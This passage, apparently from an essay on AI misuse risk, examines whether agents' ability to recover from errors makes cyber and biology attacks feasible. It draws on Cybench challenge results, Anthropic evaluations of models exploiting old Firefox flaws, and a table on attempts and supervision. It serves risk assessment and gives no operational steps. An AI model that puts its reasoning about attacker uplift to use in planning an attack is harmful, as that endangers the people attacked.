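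With one attempt per challenge, the eight models together succeeded in 31 of 320 attempts without guidance and 35 with it. Four models did better with guidance, one did the same and three did slightly worse. The researchers then gave the two strongest models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three attempts at each challenge with each of four versions of the surrounding software. Guidance raised the number of solved challenges in six of these eight combinations and didn't change it in the other two.

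Guidance made a clearer difference to how hard a challenge the agents could solve. Unguided agents solved none that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but with guidance Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one that had taken people 2 hours and 3 minutes. Part of the benefit may have come from extra steps, because guided agents had 5 for each question and unguided agents had 15 in total.

The experiment tests the second premise only indirectly, because the questions gave the agents a plan but didn't point out their mistakes. But if the agents had already had all the skills they needed and had merely lost their way, being given the right intermediate goals should have helped them more. On the hardest challenge, every model failed even after the questions directed it to the right technique. Missing knowledge or insight was probably the larger obstacle for 2024 agents on such challenges.

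Models no longer need this help. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 Cybench challenges it was tested on in all ten attempts, and that the benchmark no longer measures the best models well enough. In 2024, the best unguided model solved 17.5% of the full set in one attempt. Solutions to the challenges were already public, so newer models may have seen some in training.

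Another test in the same document shows outside help replacing recovery more directly. Anthropic asked models to exploit known flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after the testers removed the two most promising flaws. From a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that the model had recognised these two as the best candidates but could not exploit them, and explored the others less. The testers made a decision that the agent should have made itself, which was to drop those two flaws and try the others.

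### Saving labour or making a task possible

The value of better recovery depends on who would otherwise deal with the errors. The next table uses the earlier example of an agent that gets 90% of its steps right on a 30-step task. The third column gives the number of independent attempts needed for a 95% chance of success. The last column gives the average number of errors per run that a person would have to fix if they repaired every one the agent didn't.

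| Share of errors the agent recovers from | Success in one attempt, without help | Attempts needed | Errors left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 70 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 13 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 74% | 3 | 0.3 |
| 0.99 | 97% | 1 | 0.03 |

A skilled group that can repair the agent's errors can complete the task in every row. Better recovery saves the group labour and lets it run more attacks at once. If its members have time to fix 30 errors a week, they can complete 20 runs when the agent recovers from half its errors and 100 when it recovers from nine-tenths. The real saving would be smaller if the agent's errors gave no obvious sign, because people would still have to read through its work to find them.

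An unskilled person can't make up for an agent's failure to recover from its errors. In Active Site's trial, more than half of the novices who attempted DNA assembly with AI help were still following an unworkable plan in their last attempt. When the user is unskilled or nobody supervises the agent, the agent's own recovery may determine whether the task can be done.

Restarts weaken even this conclusion, since an unsupervised agent that succeeds 21% of the time needs only 13 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. Recovery is most likely to be decisive where a failed attempt does lasting damage, where every attempt fails in the same way, or where nobody can tell a success from a failure. The second premise is therefore more plausible for a novice or an unsupervised agent than for a state-sponsored group that already has experts.

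The two effects can overlap. If an attack needs a month of expert supervision, a group with one expert may never attempt it. Cutting the supervision to a day would make the attack newly possible for that group, even though the only change is that it takes less labor.

### Materials, access and intent

Other barriers may stop people before errors do. A laboratory task requires materials, and an attack on industrial equipment requires access to it. Most people also don't want to cause serious harm. Access to the best models is another barrier. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the company currently provides this model to vetted organisations, because its skill in cybersecurity and biology could be used for good or harm. A novice without approval can't benefit from the model's ability to recover from errors, at least until a similar model is available without such checks.

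Poor error recovery can still matter as a barrier even when there are others. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out an attack, and 20 of them have the materials and access. If better recovery raises those 20 people's chance of success from 5% to 50%, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 1 to 10, although the other barriers still stop 980 people. If nobody has the materials, the number stays at zero.

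The size of the increase depends on who those 20 people are. If most are experts who would succeed half the time anyway, better recovery adds little. It adds most when people who lack the skill can get the materials and access. This is often true of network intrusion, which mainly requires a computer and a capable model. In laboratory biology, people who have the equipment are more likely to have the training too.

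Intent also depends partly on the other barriers. Someone who would never spend a year learning how to carry out an attack might try one if an agent could do the work in an evening.
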